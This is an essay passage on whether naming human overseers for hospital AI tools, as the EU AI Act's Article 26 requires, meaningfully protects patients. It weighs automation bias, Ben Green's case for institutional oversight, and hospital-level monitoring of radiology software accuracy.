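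### Whether a named overseer is a real safeguard

The AI Act and the English standards rely on particular people to keep the technology safe, and American law relies on the physician. Critics argue that these arrangements mainly determine who is blamed.

It helps to have a named person because a fault can last for weeks when everyone assumes that someone else is watching, and because somebody needs the authority to switch the tool off at night. Clinicians also do catch errors, as the Nottingham readers did when they dismissed many of the software's false marks. Article 26 requires the hospital to name its overseers and to give them training, authority and support.

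The first argument against this is that people are poor at noticing what a tool leaves out. When the software missed a cancer, the same readers caught it much less often than their unassisted performance would suggest. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner named Walter says people can't always judge an AI's decision well, partly because its reasoning is unclear.

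*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on work by Ben Green, who criticised policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green proposes oversight by institutions instead. An organisation would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that it works, and the decision would need democratic review and approval. The requirement for evidence transfers easily to medicine, though democratic approval of each hospital's fracture software seems excessive.

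The critics are most convincing about faults a single clinician cannot see. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, about 30 of which show cancer. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses three more cancers a year, and the radiologist may not learn of them until much later. Holding the radiologist responsible would blame someone who has no way to detect the decline. Only the hospital, or several hospitals together, can collect enough cases to detect it.

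A clinician is much better placed to catch a false mark on the image in front of them, if they have time to look. So it makes sense to hold clinicians responsible for how they handle individual cases, and the hospital for staffing, monitoring and the choice of tool. The hospital can also test its overseers by planting errors in archived cases. If most overseers miss the errors, the hospital needs to change how they work, because appointing a different overseer is unlikely to help.

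The overseer's power to stop the tool also depends on the fallback. A duty radiologist who knows that nobody can read the scans in the software's place will be slow to switch it off, even if the hospital has formally authorized them to do so.
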